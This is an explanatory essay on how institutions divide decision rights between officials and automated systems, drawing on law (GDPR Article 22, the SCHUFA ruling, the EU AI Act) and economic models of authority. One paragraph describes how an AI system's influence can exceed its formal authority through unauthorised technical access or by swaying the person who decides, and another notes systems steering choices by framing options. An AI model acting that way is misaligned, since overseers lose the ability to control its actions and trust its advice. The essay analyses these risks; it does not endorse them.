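# Dividing decision rights between people and automated systems in shared institutional decisions

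## What a decision right is and how a person and a machine can share one

A decision right is the recognised power to take one step in a decision: to propose an outcome, approve it, refuse it, override it, hear an appeal against it or break a tie. Institutions have long divided these rights among several people. A clerk prepares a file, a manager signs it, an auditor can stop the payment and a tribunal can reopen the case. Many institutions now give some of these steps to an automated system, meaning any machine that produces a verdict or an action. Such systems range from fixed points formulas to language models, which are programs that learn from large amounts of text to produce their own. The person and the machine then share one decision, which might be about a grant, a budget, a driving manoeuvre or a board vote. Someone has to settle which steps each may take and what happens when they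 disagree.

Accuracy is a reason to give a system a decision right, but somebody with the power to give that right still has to do so. A junior clerk who assesses a file correctly still cannot sign it. *Agentic Artifact Creation* (2026), on AI systems that make images, charts and other artefacts, similarly notes that a model may have high certainty about a decision it has no right to make.

### The steps of one decision

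Take an invented city office that awards grants for home repairs. An official and a scoring system both look at every application, and other people can come in later. The office could hand out the rights like this:

| Decision right | What the holder may do | A possible holder |
|---|---|---|
| Propose | Put forward a verdict for others to act on | The scoring system |
| Approve | Make the proposed verdict take effect | The official |
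| Refuse | Block it; a veto is the power to block an outcome without the power to impose another | The budget officer |
| Override | Replace another party's verdict with one's own | The head of the office |
| Hear an appeal | Reopen the decision when the applicant objects | A review panel |
| Break a tie | Decide only when the others split, by a casting vote or as an arbiter (a third party who sees only the disputed cases) | A second official |

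Almost any other combination is possible. The system might approve small grants outright while every refusal goes to the official. Or it might check the official's work but have no power to hold anything up. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026) describes this last arrangement in research teams of people and AI agents, where a critic may spot a problem but lack the authority to stop the work. A reviewer therefore learns little from a general assurance that there is "a human in the loop". *Agentic Artifact Creation* recommends attaching permission to particular decisions and actions instead.

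The allocation can also change while a decision is under way. *Cognitive Reapportionment and the Art of Letting Go* (Konsynski, Kathuria and Karhade, 2024) treats a business decision as a chain of elements, each of which a firm can assign to a person or a system, and distinguishes the first assignment from later reassignments. It gives the example of a soldier and a horse delivering a fragile pot. The soldier holds it while fording the river, and the horse carries it over the rocks. The soldier decides each time who carries the pot, which suggests a right missing from the table above, the right to change who holds the other rights. A supplier that can change the scoring system's pass mark without asking anyone influences every grant decision.

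### Authority on paper and in practice

Economists distinguish formal authority, the right to decide under the rules, from real authority, which is effective control over the outcome, whoever holds the formal right. Suppose the official must sign every grant, has several hundred files to clear by Friday and signs whatever the system proposes. The official still has formal authority, but the system's scores determine who gets the money.

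*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of catastrophic risk, describes two ways a system's influence can exceed its formal authority. The system may have technical access beyond what it is authorised to use, or it may sway the person who holds the decision right. The second is more likely in the grant office. Review offers some protection only if reviewers have adequate information, competence and time, and can refuse in practice. The official with the Friday deadline lacks at least the time.

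Engin and Hand (2025), in *Towards Adaptive Categories*, say this has already happened in lending. Lenders classed their credit-scoring software as decision support, but it gained de facto authority as human reviewers deferred to it. Engin and Hand take the example from earlier research and add no figures of their own. To catch the same drift in hospitals, they propose auditing how often clinicians override a diagnostic system. That seems a sensible thing to count, though a low rate is ambiguous, since the clinicians may have stopped judging for themselves or the system may usually be right.

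Real authority can also shift to the person. A formula may hold the formal right to refuse every application that scores under sixty points, but the official who enters the applicant's circumstances may have learned which entries raise the score enough to avoid refusal, and can then influence the outcome.

A second distinction is whether the rules give the two parties the same powers. A design is symmetric if the parties could swap places without changing any outcome, and asymmetric otherwise. This can be checked by listing the outcome for every pair of verdicts, exchanging the names, and seeing whether any outcome changes. Requiring a yes from both the official and the system to approve a grant is symmetric, because one yes and one no means refusal whichever of them objected. If the system proposes and the official decides, the design is asymmetric, because exchanging them reverses the outcome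 of every disputed case.

If an official and an automated system each have one vote, and both a grant and a refusal require a majority, then one yes and one no produces neither. This is a deadlock, a state in which the parties disagree and the rules produce no decision. Something still happens when there is no decision, so every such design has a fallback, written or not. For example, the application lapses, last year's budget continues, or the car stops. Fallbacks are rarely neutral. If a lapsed application means no grant, the party that voted to refuse gets its way, so the design favours refusal even though it treats the two voters alike. Equal votes can also be unequal in practice, for instance when the official sees the system's score before voting but the system receives nothing from the official.

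### Ranking how much the machine does

The older literature on people and machines mostly dealt with how to divide work between them, and its vocabulary still shapes how designers talk about control. Fitts, Henneman and colleagues (1951), in *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System*, compared what each does better. They credited people with keener senses, recognition of patterns under changing conditions, flexibility, judgment drawn from long memory, and inductive reasoning (forming a general principle from many observations). They rated machines higher on speed, power, routine work, computation, short-term storage and doing several things at once. Later writers nicknamed the list MABA–MABA, for "men are better at, machines are better at". A designer who took it literally would automate whatever the machine does better and leave the rest to people.

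Such comparisons become outdated, and the 1951 report warned that nobody could foresee what machines would one day do. It stated that no one had yet built a machine capable of inductive reasoning. In 2024, Konsynski and colleagues assigned deduction and, to some extent, induction to machines, and reserved only abduction, the forming of plausible explanations, for people. An office that divides decision rights by comparative skill therefore has to reconsider the division whenever the machine changes.

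Part of the 1951 report by Fitts and colleagues concerns authority. People who must watch a machine through long idle stretches grow bored and inattentive, so Fitts and colleagues concluded that machines should generally monitor people rather than the reverse. For example, equipment should make it impossible for anyone to assign two aircraft to the same block of space. This would let a machine veto a human decision, and the report's foreword says that readers can be expected to dispute the idea. For dividing responsibility among people, such as pilots and ground controllers, they proposed that the best-informed person should decide, other things being equal.

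The best-known scale of automation comes from *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), which reviewed how operators and computers could share control of remotely operated submersibles. Its ten levels run from a person who does everything to a computer that decides and acts by itself. At low levels the computer offers options, and a little higher it suggests one. Around the middle it carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and at the next level it goes ahead unless the person stops it in time. Engineers have since graded driving automation on a similar scale. Sheridan remarked in 2000 that people had taken the level descriptions more seriously than expected.

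In the same year, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens refined the idea by splitting a task into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Each stage can have its own level of automation. The grant office might almost fully automate gathering documents and paying out money, automate the scoring as well, and leave the choice to the official, with only a suggestion on the screen. Giving each stage its own level improves on using one number for the whole system, and it comes close to the table of decision rights above.

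A scale of automation levels ranks how much the machine does, but a designer also needs to know who prevails in a disagreement. For example, two offices might each use a system that scores every application for home repair grants and drafts every letter, which an official must release before it is sent. Both offices would rank the same on the scale. In the first, the official can change a drafted refusal to a grant, so a family wrongly refused by the system can still get its roof repaired. In the second, the official can only hold the letter back, and held applications lapse at the end of the year, so the same family gets nothing.

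A system's share of the work can differ even more from its share of the power. An office could let the system process and pay every claim unaided, near the top of the ladder, while an official keeps the right to reverse any payment within thirty days. Another office, near the bottom, could have staff do all the reading and writing by hand but bar them from awarding a grant to any applicant whom a simple formula rejects. Staff in the second office cannot overrule the machine, even though it does almost none of the work.

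### Separating authority from autonomy and accountability

More recent schemes therefore measure several things at once. *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment* (2026), on supply chains, defines autonomy as the degree to which an agent can operate without the involvement of another entity, human or artificial, and warns against equating it with delegated decision authority. Engin (2025), in *Human-AI Governance (HAIG)*, adds accountability, for three dimensions in total: decision authority (who decides), process autonomy (how much human involvement the execution requires), and accountability configuration (who answers for the outcome).

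Autonomy and authority need separate entries because one can change without the other. Engin and Hand describe a financial algorithm that runs with little supervision and flags suspect transactions for a person to review, so it has high autonomy but limited authority. If the same algorithm could decline transactions itself, its authority would rise while its autonomy stayed the same, and they argue that it would then need stronger safeguards. Accountability can lag behind changes in both. For example, if clinicians come to follow an advisory system almost every time, rules that the hospital wrote for mere advice no longer fit. One possible problem in such cases is a responsibility gap, an outcome that no party could have prevented alone.

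Some evidence suggests that people who use these systems make a similar separation. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), a study of people's preferences for AI agents in everyday life and at work, distinguishes how much of a task the AI performs, how involved the person stays and how far the AI directs the activity. Participants who wanted the AI to lead also tended to want more automation, but wanting to collaborate with it was not independently linked to wanting more automation. Many described workflows in which the AI did large parts of the job and a person kept authority at the important decision points. These preferences do not show that such an arrangement works.

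Engin acknowledges that no long-run study has yet tested the three-dimension scheme against real deployments and that validated measures for the dimensions do not exist. The scheme also treats decision authority as a continuum from human-led to AI-led, so a position halfway along it does not settle whose decision stands when the person and the machine disagree. Engin and Hand suggest building the measure from components, including the allocation of decision rights, the ability to override and the power of final approval. For design purposes, those components are more useful than any score that combines them. The three dimensions are most useful as a reminder to record, beside each right, how much supervision its exercise needs and who answers for it.

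### The grant office in numbers

The invented office receives 1,000 applications, of which 400 deserve a grant and 600 do not. The official, working alone, approves 90% of the deserving applications and 10% of the undeserving ones. This results in 360 correct grants, 60 mistaken grants and 40 mistaken rejections, for a total of 100 errors. The scoring system approves 80% of the deserving applications and 20% of the undeserving ones. This results in 320 correct grants, 120 mistaken grants and 80 mistaken rejections, for a total of 200 errors.

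Within each group, the official and the system make errors independently, so we can multiply their rates. The probability that both approve a deserving application is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, which gives 288 of the 400. We can calculate the other cells the same way.

| | Both approve | Only the official approves | Only the system approves | Both refuse | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deserving | 288 | 72 | 32 | 8 | 400 |
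| Undeserving | 12 | 48 | 108 | 432 | 600 |
| All | 300 | 120 | 140 | 440 | 1,000 |

The official and the system agree on 740 applications and disagree on 260. The outcomes of those 260, more than a quarter of the caseload, depend on rules that a statement such as "the official and the system decide together" leaves out. Whether an official can reverse a drafted refusal or only hold the letter matters for the 120 applications that only the official would approve. The official and the system are also both wrong on 20 of the 740 applications on which they agree.

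This example is easier than a real decision in two ways. A real office has no list of the 400 households that deserve a grant, so it cannot look up these rates. Real deciders also often make correlated errors, which fall on the same cases more often than chance would produce, for instance because both deciders rely on the same incomplete form. Such correlation would raise the number of shared mistakes above 20 even if neither party's own error rate changed.

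It is best to start dividing the rights over these applications with the law, because it may reserve some steps for a person regardless of which division the calculations support. The next step is to choose who has the final say, and then the rule for combining two verdicts into one decision. If that rule can produce a tie, the office needs a tie rule before the first tie occurs. It makes sense to fit the design to its setting only after these choices, since decisions about a budget, in a moving vehicle and on a board differ in how long they can wait and in what happens if nobody decides. The last step is to test the design on real cases to find out whether the parties actually use the powers the rules give them.

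## Checking which decisions the law reserves for a person

Before an office divides a decision between an official and a system, a reviewer should check what the law would allow if the official were absent. Each outcome then falls into one of four classes.

| Class | What the law requires | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A person must decide | The outcome takes effect only after a person has decided | A German permit that officials may grant or withhold at their discretion |
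| A person must be able to intervene | The machine's verdict may take effect, but a person can change it | An online loan contract that software concludes in the EU |
| The machine may decide one way only | One verdict takes effect unaided, and the opposite verdict needs a person | A face-recognition system, whose matches need human confirmation but whose non-matches do not |
| The machine may decide alone | Nobody has to be available before or after | A reminder that a document is missing |

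The reviewer should classify each outcome separately, because the same scoring system might send reminders, approve grants and refuse them, and the law may treat each differently. If two laws put an outcome in different classes, the office has to follow the stricter law. Most of the general rules come from data protection, AI and administrative law, but vehicle law and company law have their own rules, for instance on who may be a company director.

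### When a person must decide

The EU's broadest rule is Article 22 of its personal data law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The article remains in force, according to Eduverse's *Automated individual decision-making*. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The regulation's preamble gives the examples of automatic refusal of an online credit application and recruitment without any human involvement.

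An organisation may fully automate such a decision only if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it and provides safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. These exceptions are narrower for decisions that use sensitive data, such as data on health, ethnic origin or religion.

Lawyers disagreed for years over whether Article 22 bans these decisions or only lets people object to them. *Article 22 GDPR on Automated Individual Decision-Making* (Thouvenin, Früh and Henseler, 2022) examines the dispute in detail. The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) answered the question in its *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber)* (2023), which treats the article as a prohibition in principle that applies even if nobody invokes it. An office that no exception covers therefore cannot fully automate its decisions and wait for complaints.

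The SCHUFA case is named after a German credit agency that scores how likely people are to repay and passes the scores to lenders and other clients. One lender refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from the agency. She asked SCHUFA to disclose the data it held about her and to erase entries she considered wrong. The agency told her the score and outlined its methods but, citing trade secrecy, withheld the individual factors and their weights. It added that its clients made the actual decisions.

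The court applied three conditions: there must be a decision, it must rest solely on automated processing, and it must have legal or similarly significant effects. The court read "decision" broadly enough to include calculating a score, and nobody disputed that SCHUFA's scoring was automated. For the effects, the court relied on the German court's finding that banks refused a consumer loan in almost all cases when the score was insufficient. Because the lender drew strongly on the score, the court concluded that the score was itself a decision under Article 22.

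The court was concerned that the opposite answer would leave a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the agency would not have to explain the logic behind the score to the applicant. The bank might have to, but it generally would not have the information.

The ruling sets no percentage at which reliance becomes strong, and it concerned a score that one organisation passed to another. If an office runs its own scoring system, the more direct question is whether the official's decision adds anything to the score. An office that almost always follows the score would have difficulty relying on its description of the score as advice.

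German administrative law uses a different test, based on the kind of judgment a decision requires. Section 35a of the administrative procedure act, in Lexmea's *Verwaltungsverfahrensgesetz*, allows an authority to issue a decision fully automatically only if a legal provision permits this and the authority has neither discretion nor a margin of assessment. Discretion is the freedom to choose what to do once the conditions are met, for example whether to support a household that qualifies. A margin of assessment is room for judgment about whether a condition is met at all, for example whether a candidate is suitable for a post. If either exists, an official has to take part. The system's accuracy doesn't affect this test.

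Guckelberger (2024) reports in *Algorithmenbasierte Verwaltungsentscheidungen* that most German states have copied section 35a into their own law. The section bars only full automation and does not specify how much of the decision the official must make.

### When a person must be able to intervene

Even when an exception to Article 22 allows an automated decision to take effect, a person must be available to intervene. If the organisation relies on a contract or on consent, it must at least let people obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. If it relies on a law that authorises the automation, that law must provide safeguards, which the CJEU held must include at least the same rights.

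As a general rule, UK law now lets an organisation take significant decisions by automated means alone if it informs people about them and lets them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. This rule is in Articles 22A to 22D of the UK's version of the GDPR, which replaced Article 22 and sit under the original title, *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016). Parliament made the change in 2025, and a set of ministerial regulations, *The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 (Commencement No. 6)* (2026), brought it into force on 5 February 2026. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision-making guidance* quotes the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, which describes the shift as one "from a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards".

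UK law still requires a person to be involved in some significant decisions. An organisation may fully automate a significant decision that uses sensitive data only if the person the decision is about has explicitly consented to the use of all the personal data behind it, or if a contract or a law provides the basis and there is also a substantial public interest. An organisation also can't fully automate a significant decision if it relies on "recognised legitimate interests", a new legal ground for using personal data.

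Under the UK text, a decision is "solely automated" if there is no meaningful human involvement in taking it. Anyone assessing this must consider how far the decision came from profiling, the automated evaluation of personal characteristics. The articles do not define "meaningful", but ministers may specify by regulation which cases count. The ICO is consulting on draft guidance on the new provisions, *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026).

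Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires AI systems that the act classes as high-risk to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The European Commission's *Article 14*, which gives the text as amended to July 2026, requires that overseers be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, remain aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse that output in any particular situation and to bring the system to a safe stop. Overseers must have these abilities "as appropriate and proportionate", but Article 14 does not generally require a person to look at every case.

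Article 14 calls for a power to override decisions, while the GDPR calls for something closer to a power to hear appeals. An overseer acts on their own initiative and may catch a mistake before the letter goes out. Under the GDPR, the applicant has to know about the decision and object to it to start the process. An office may need both powers. The laws also cover different systems, since Article 22 of the GDPR applies to automated processing of any kind, including a simple points formula.

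The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet, because an amending regulation known as the Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them. The National Law Review reports that the start date for the stand-alone systems in Annex III, which include those for employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For systems under the product legislation in Annex I, the date is 2 August 2028, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* from AKOS, the Slovenian communications regulator. The Luxembourg business federation FEDIL also lists a final deadline of 2 August 2030 for certain high-risk systems that public authorities use. Article 22 of the GDPR still applies to any of these systems that takes significant decisions about individuals.

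### When the machine may decide one way only

A law can require a person to confirm one outcome but not the other when wrongly reaching the first would do more harm. Article 14 of the EU AI Act has this effect for remote biometric identification, which means recognising people at a distance, for example by their faces. The organisation may not act on an identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it.

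Suppose a stadium lawfully uses cameras to spot banned spectators. If the system finds a match, stewards may not turn the spectator away until two people have each confirmed it. The two-person rule does not require anyone to check when the system finds no match and the spectator walks in.

Two confirmations may protect the spectator less than two independent checks would. The act's preamble, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, allows both people to come from the same organisation and one of them to be the system's operator. Both may also be looking at the same blurred image, so their errors could be correlated. The requirement also does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate.

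The same principle could work for public benefits, with software that may approve claims but not refuse them. In *AllotNet*, Nowak (2026) proposes a related rule for humanitarian aid, as a design principle rather than a law. The system ranks households and builds a queue for human review, but may not reject anyone on its own. Nowak has so far trained the model only on synthetic data, so there is no evidence yet of how the rule works with real households.

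Article 22 has no general exemption for favourable decisions. An automatic approval also has legal effects, so an office that automates approvals and leaves refusals to its staff still needs one of the article's exceptions to cover the approvals. The prohibition applies even if no successful applicant complains.

A fixed budget makes one-way rules harder to apply, because every automatic approval leaves less money for everyone else. Households at the bottom of a queue may get nothing although nobody refused them, so a rule against automatic refusals protects them only if an official reaches their files while there is still money to award. Nowak cites the Novissi programme in Togo, which ranked households by mobile-phone data to reach the poorest 29%. In a rural evaluation, the ranking missed 53% of the eligible households. If a ranking largely determines who gets paid before the money runs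 out, the reasoning in SCHUFA suggests that the ranking may itself be a decision.

### When the machine may decide alone

Some German provisions let a machine issue a decision with no official involved. Under *§ 10a Vollständig automatisierter Erlass von Bescheiden*, public broadcasters may issue licence-fee notices fully automatically if the decision involves neither discretion nor a margin of assessment. Guckelberger explains that German tax and social law allow full automation unless there is reason for an official to handle the individual case. These areas involve large numbers of decisions, and fixed rules often determine the result.

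Even a fee notice is not quite a decision that a machine can make alone. German law lets the broadcaster send one without an official's involvement, but the notice has legal effects for the recipient, so the GDPR still requires safeguards, including human intervention if the recipient requests it.

In the EU and the UK, the decisions about individuals that a machine may make alone are therefore mainly those without legal or similarly significant effects. Acknowledging an application and asking for a missing document usually qualify. A reviewer should still check what happens next, because an automatic request is the first step of a refusal if the application lapses when the applicant doesn't answer within ten days.

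### The dispute over human review

Supporters of these rules argue that they give the affected person a way to contest a decision and ensure that someone is responsible for it. A way to contest the decision mattered in SCHUFA because the agency would not disclose its weights to the applicant, and lenders generally do not know them. In *Human-controllable AI*, Liu and Xu (2025) argue that there is a clear framework for assigning responsibility if people can prove that they exercised reasonable control at the critical stage, but that nobody can say who should answer if people give up control entirely. They would match the person's role to the risk, so that AI might handle data entry alone but only assist in surgery. They concede that "meaningful human control" has no universally accepted definition.

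Critics reply that an organisation can satisfy such rules with nominal review. *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that the act relies on human oversight without evidence that such oversight works. The governance specialists in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* make the milder point that oversight depends on whether the reviewer has enough AI literacy, training and authority to notice that something is wrong.

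Some evidence from the UK supports the critics' concern. The ICO spoke with 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026 and concluded that many of those automating recruitment were likely relying on solely automated decisions. According to Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment*, employers did not realise they were doing so. The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) also mentions evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently. Thirty conversations cannot establish how common the problem is, but they suggest that an employer can believe a person is making a decision that the law treats as solely automated.

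Nominal review does not satisfy the UK rule, because a decision that a person signs without meaningful involvement still counts as solely automated. The SCHUFA ruling has a similar effect when a lender relies strongly on an outside score. The critics have a better case against Article 14, because an organisation could give a trained overseer a working override that the overseer never uses and still meet much of the article's wording. None of these rules sets a minimum time per file or a rate at which reviewers should disagree with the machine. Much of the dispute is therefore about whether anyone can distinguish real review from nominal review, which requires tests on actual cases.

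### Sorting the grant office's decisions

The class of a home repair grant depends on the country, the data and how much the scheme's rules leave undecided. The table assumes that applicants are individuals and that a grant or refusal affects them significantly.

| Outcome | Circumstances | Class |
|---|---|---|
| Request for a missing document | The application stays open | The machine may decide alone |
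| Grant or refusal | A German scheme under which the office may choose among qualifying households | A person must decide |
| Grant or refusal | A German scheme with a fixed entitlement and a law that authorises automation | A person must be able to intervene |
| Grant or refusal | A UK scheme that uses only income and property data | A person must be able to intervene |
| Grant or refusal | A UK scheme that uses health data and meets neither condition for automating such decisions | A person must decide |
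| Grant | An EU scheme whose authorising law covers automatic approvals but not refusals | The machine may decide one way only |

A small change to a scheme can move a decision into a different legal class. For example, if a UK office starts giving priority to disabled residents, it will probably process health data and may have to bring an official back into decisions it had lawfully automated.

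The AI Act may add a requirement. Its Annex III covers AI systems that public authorities, or others on their behalf, use to evaluate eligibility for essential public assistance. If repair grants count as essential assistance and the scoring system counts as AI, the official will need to be able to override or reverse the system's output once the duties apply. An official who can only hold back a refusal letter until the application lapses would hardly be able to do that.

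If a formula rejects everyone who scores below sixty points and staff cannot override it, each refusal is based on the formula alone, no matter how much of the other work staff do by hand.

The office can use its figures to check roughly how much the official adds. The system would refuse 560 of the 1,000 applications. An official who judged every file independently would approve 120 of those, or about 21%, while one who signed whatever the system proposed would approve none. The second official's behavior is close to the pattern in SCHUFA.

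If the office let the system approve grants but not refuse them, the official would have to read only those 560 files. The other 440 applicants, including 120 who do not deserve a grant, would get their money without human review. Under the GDPR, the office would also need a legal basis for automating those 440 approvals.

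## Deciding who gets the final say

The final say is the right to settle a case when the person and the machine disagree. If the law lets an institution choose who has it, the choice depends on accuracy, private information, conflicting aims, the time available, reversibility and the effort that each arrangement induces. These factors often favor different choices.

Accuracy is the easiest criterion to measure. In the hypothetical grant office, the official is right in 180 of the 260 disputed applications, so on accuracy alone the official should have the final say. But an average can hide a group of applications on which the machine does better.

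A person may have information that the system lacks, and this can matter more than the system's better average accuracy. For example, an official who has visited a house may know that the damp comes from a broken gutter, which appears nowhere on the form. The official does not need to have the final say if they can add this to the file in a form the system can use. But when such information is hard to turn into data, it is safer to let the person who has it decide.

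The parties may also have different aims. The official may prefer applications that need little paperwork, while a supplier may have tuned the system to hold down spending. A party whose aims conflict with the other's can do damage even without the final say. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026), on AI advice to managers, notes that a system can steer the choice by selecting the options and framing the trade-offs.

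Institutions should consider how quickly a decision is needed together with how easily it can be reversed. If a decision has to come within a second, a person may be unable to examine the machine's choice, and a right to overrule it means little. The machine can still act first if someone can easily undo the result. For example, an office can cancel a grant for a new roof before the builder starts, but cancelling is harder once the builder has removed the old one.

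The least obvious consideration is that having the final say affects how hard people work to find the right answer. Economists have modeled this effect.

### Aghion and Tirole's model of authority

Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, modelled a superior and a subordinate looking for a project to carry out. In the grant office, these could be the head and an official choosing a repair plan for a house. The plans all look alike at first, and some are so bad that anyone who knows nothing about them would rather choose none.

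The head's favourite plan is worth B to the head. The official's favourite is worth b to the official, perhaps because it needs the fewest inspections. If the official's favourite goes ahead, the head gets αB on average. Likewise, the official gets βb on average from the head's favourite. Both α and β are above 0 and at most 1, and the closer they are to 1, the better the head's and official's aims match.

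Each of them can study the plans. The head learns what every plan is worth with probability E, and the official does so with probability e. Studying harder raises the probability but costs effort. If the head has formal authority, the head's expected payoff, before subtracting the cost of effort, is

EB + (1 − E)eαB.

The first term covers the cases in which the head knows the plans and picks the best one. In the second, only the official knows them, so the head accepts the official's proposal for fear of picking something worse. If the official has formal authority instead, the head's payoff is

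eαB + (1 − e)EB.

If only one of them knows the plans, that person's preferred plan goes ahead no matter who has formal authority. Formal authority therefore changes the outcome only when both know the plans and want different ones. An overloaded head loses real authority to the official, much as the official with the Friday deadline lost it to the scoring system.

Authority also affects how hard the official works. When the head has authority, increasing the official's chance of learning the plans is worth (1 − E)b per unit of probability to the official, because the knowledge is useless whenever the head knows too. When the official has authority, it is worth (1 − βE)b, which is at least as much. Delegation therefore encourages initiative but gives the head less control.

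The head should keep decisions she already understands well, since the official's initiative adds little there. She should delegate decisions that matter little to her and a lot to the official. When a decision is urgent, she has less time to investigate, so real authority shifts to the official. If their aims conflict sharply, an official she can overrule may withhold information that an independent official would share.

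Aghion and Tirole also describe an arrangement between full control and full delegation. The subordinate acts without prior approval, and the superior can stop the project later, but stopping it causes some loss. She then intervenes only if letting it continue would be worse, so the harder a decision is to reverse, the more real authority goes to whoever acts first.

Aghion and Tirole compare this mathematical theory with examples of how companies delegate, but they say that only more thorough studies could provide conclusive evidence.

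### Why a better AI can make an organisation worse off

In *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020) adapted the model by replacing the superior's own investigation with an AI. The AI learns every project's value with probability E, without effort, and recommends the one the organisation prefers. The organisation first gives formal authority to either the AI or the person, and the person then decides how hard to work. The party without authority then reports what it has found, and the party with authority chooses a project.

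The organisation's payoff is EB + (1 − E)eαB if the AI has authority and eαB + (1 − e)EB if the person has it. These are the two formulas above without the superior's cost of effort. The person works less hard when the AI has authority, because their findings then count only if the AI has found nothing. Athey and colleagues describe this as the temptation to "fall asleep at the wheel". The person's effort also falls as the AI improves, whoever has authority.

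A numerical example shows how large the loss can be. Let B and b both equal 1, and let effort e reduce the person's payoff by e²/2. The person then chooses e = 1 − E when the AI has authority and e = 1 − βE when they have it themselves. The table uses α = 0.8 and β = 0.5.

| Chance that the AI learns the answer | Chance that the person does, if the AI has authority | Organisation's payoff | Chance that the person does, if the person has authority | Organisation's payoff |
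|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 0.80 | 100% | 0.80 |
| 37.5% | 62.5% | 0.69 | 81.3% | 0.72 |
| 75% | 25% | 0.80 | 62.5% | 0.78 |
| 100% | 0% | 1.00 | 50% | 0.90 |

Without an AI, the organisation gets 0.80. An AI that learns the answer 37.5% of the time lowers this to 0.69 if it has authority, because the person makes less effort and in about 23% of cases nobody knows the answer. The AI has to learn the answer 75% of the time before the organisation gets 0.80 again. Giving the person authority reduces the loss but does not remove it. If the organisation had to use the AI, it would do better with the person in charge until the AI learned the answer about two-thirds of the time, and with the AI in charge above that level.

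These thresholds depend on the invented numbers. This version also assumes that a person without an AI always finds the answer, which overstates how well people do alone, and its payoffs leave out the effort that the person saves. Athey and colleagues show that a better AI always helps if the person's aims are far enough from the organisation's, or if the person's effort responds only weakly to the AI.

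Athey and colleagues derive four types of AI from their model. A very reliable system can replace the person, and a weaker one can assist a well-aligned person whose effort barely changes. More strangely, an organisation might deliberately keep an AI less reliable than it could be, so that the person stays alert, or bias it towards recommendations the person dislikes, so that the person works to avoid them. A public office would have trouble defending either of these last two designs to an applicant who received a bad decision as a result. It could first try rewarding careful work directly, which the model does not include.

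The paper is a working paper with no data and no peer review. Researchers still use its result. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) repeats that an organisation may do best to keep human authority even when an AI predicts better. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) reaches the related conclusion that workers who choose for themselves when to use AI hand over more of a task than the organisation would want, because they bear the effort of doing it unaided.

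Some experiments support the effect on effort. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports a 2022 study by Dell'Acqua in which recruiters with a higher-quality AI read résumés less carefully and performed worse than recruiters with a deliberately imperfect one. *Collaborating with AI Agents* (2025) cites two more studies in which people put in less effort when the AI's predictions were confident. There is less evidence on authority itself. *From Automation to Augmentation* (2026), a framework for designing workplaces, found only nine direct pieces of evidence in the literature it collected. An office can therefore expect some loss of effort, but no study shows where its own thresholds lie.

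### Sorting decisions by structure or by risk

A typology from research on organisation design classifies joint decisions by whether the person and the machine specialise in different parts of a decision or both judge the whole of it, and by whether they work in sequence or in parallel.

| | In sequence | In parallel |
|---|---|---|
| Specialised | The system checks the applicant's income, and the official then judges the need for repairs | The system estimates the cost while the official judges the need, and the office puts the two together |
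| Not specialised | The system judges the whole application, and the official then judges it again | Both judge the whole application separately, and the office combines their verdicts |

In the typology, the final say belongs to whoever comes last in a sequence. That is formally correct, but in Aghion and Tirole's model the last party may simply accept what the first one proposes. In a parallel arrangement nobody comes last, and the rule for combining the verdicts determines the outcome. The typology does show that specialisation can avoid some disputes, since two parties who answer different questions cannot contradict each other. It is based on concepts and earlier models of learning in organisations, without data on people working with AI.

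MIT CISR's *Designing Decision Rights for AI*, a 2026 briefing from a business research centre, instead sorts decisions by ambiguity and risk. Ambiguity is how far the data leave the answer open. Risk combines the consequences of a mistake with how hard it is to reverse. The two produce four types of decision:

- Routine decisions have low ambiguity and low risk, and companies can automate them.
- Consequential decisions are clear, but mistakes are costly. AI can act within limits while people monitor it and handle exceptions.
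- Exploratory decisions are ambiguous but carry little risk, so people can experiment with AI and revise the results.
- Strategic decisions are high in both, and people should lead.

For example, One NZ, a telecommunications company in New Zealand, lets AI agents upgrade customers' plans within set limits. Its leaders had decided that prices must never be wrong. An AI agent also recommends how to manage power use in the network, but people make the decisions because they involve trade-offs between reliability, cost and customers' experience.

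The matrix is a useful starting point for sorting decisions in an office that makes many kinds, and its ambiguity scale resembles the German legal test of whether an authority has discretion. However, the matrix leaves out whether the person or the system is more accurate and how the person's effort will change. It also puts severity and reversibility on one scale, although wrongly refusing a grant can seriously affect a family and still be easy to reverse the same week.

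The matrix draws on about 30 interviews with 27 executives at nine companies. The briefing does not compare the results of companies that divided decisions this way with those of companies that did not. Simulations give some reason to doubt that one division suits every setting. In *HAAS*, Pelechano, Mestre and colleagues (2026) simulated task allocation in software engineering and manufacturing, and found that no one level of restriction on AI was always best. In manufacturing, tighter restrictions could improve performance and reduce workers' fatigue at the same time.

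### How well people and AI decide together

Experiments suggest that people often don't know when to follow a machine and when to overrule it. If they reliably did, it would usually be best to give them the machine's advice and the final say.

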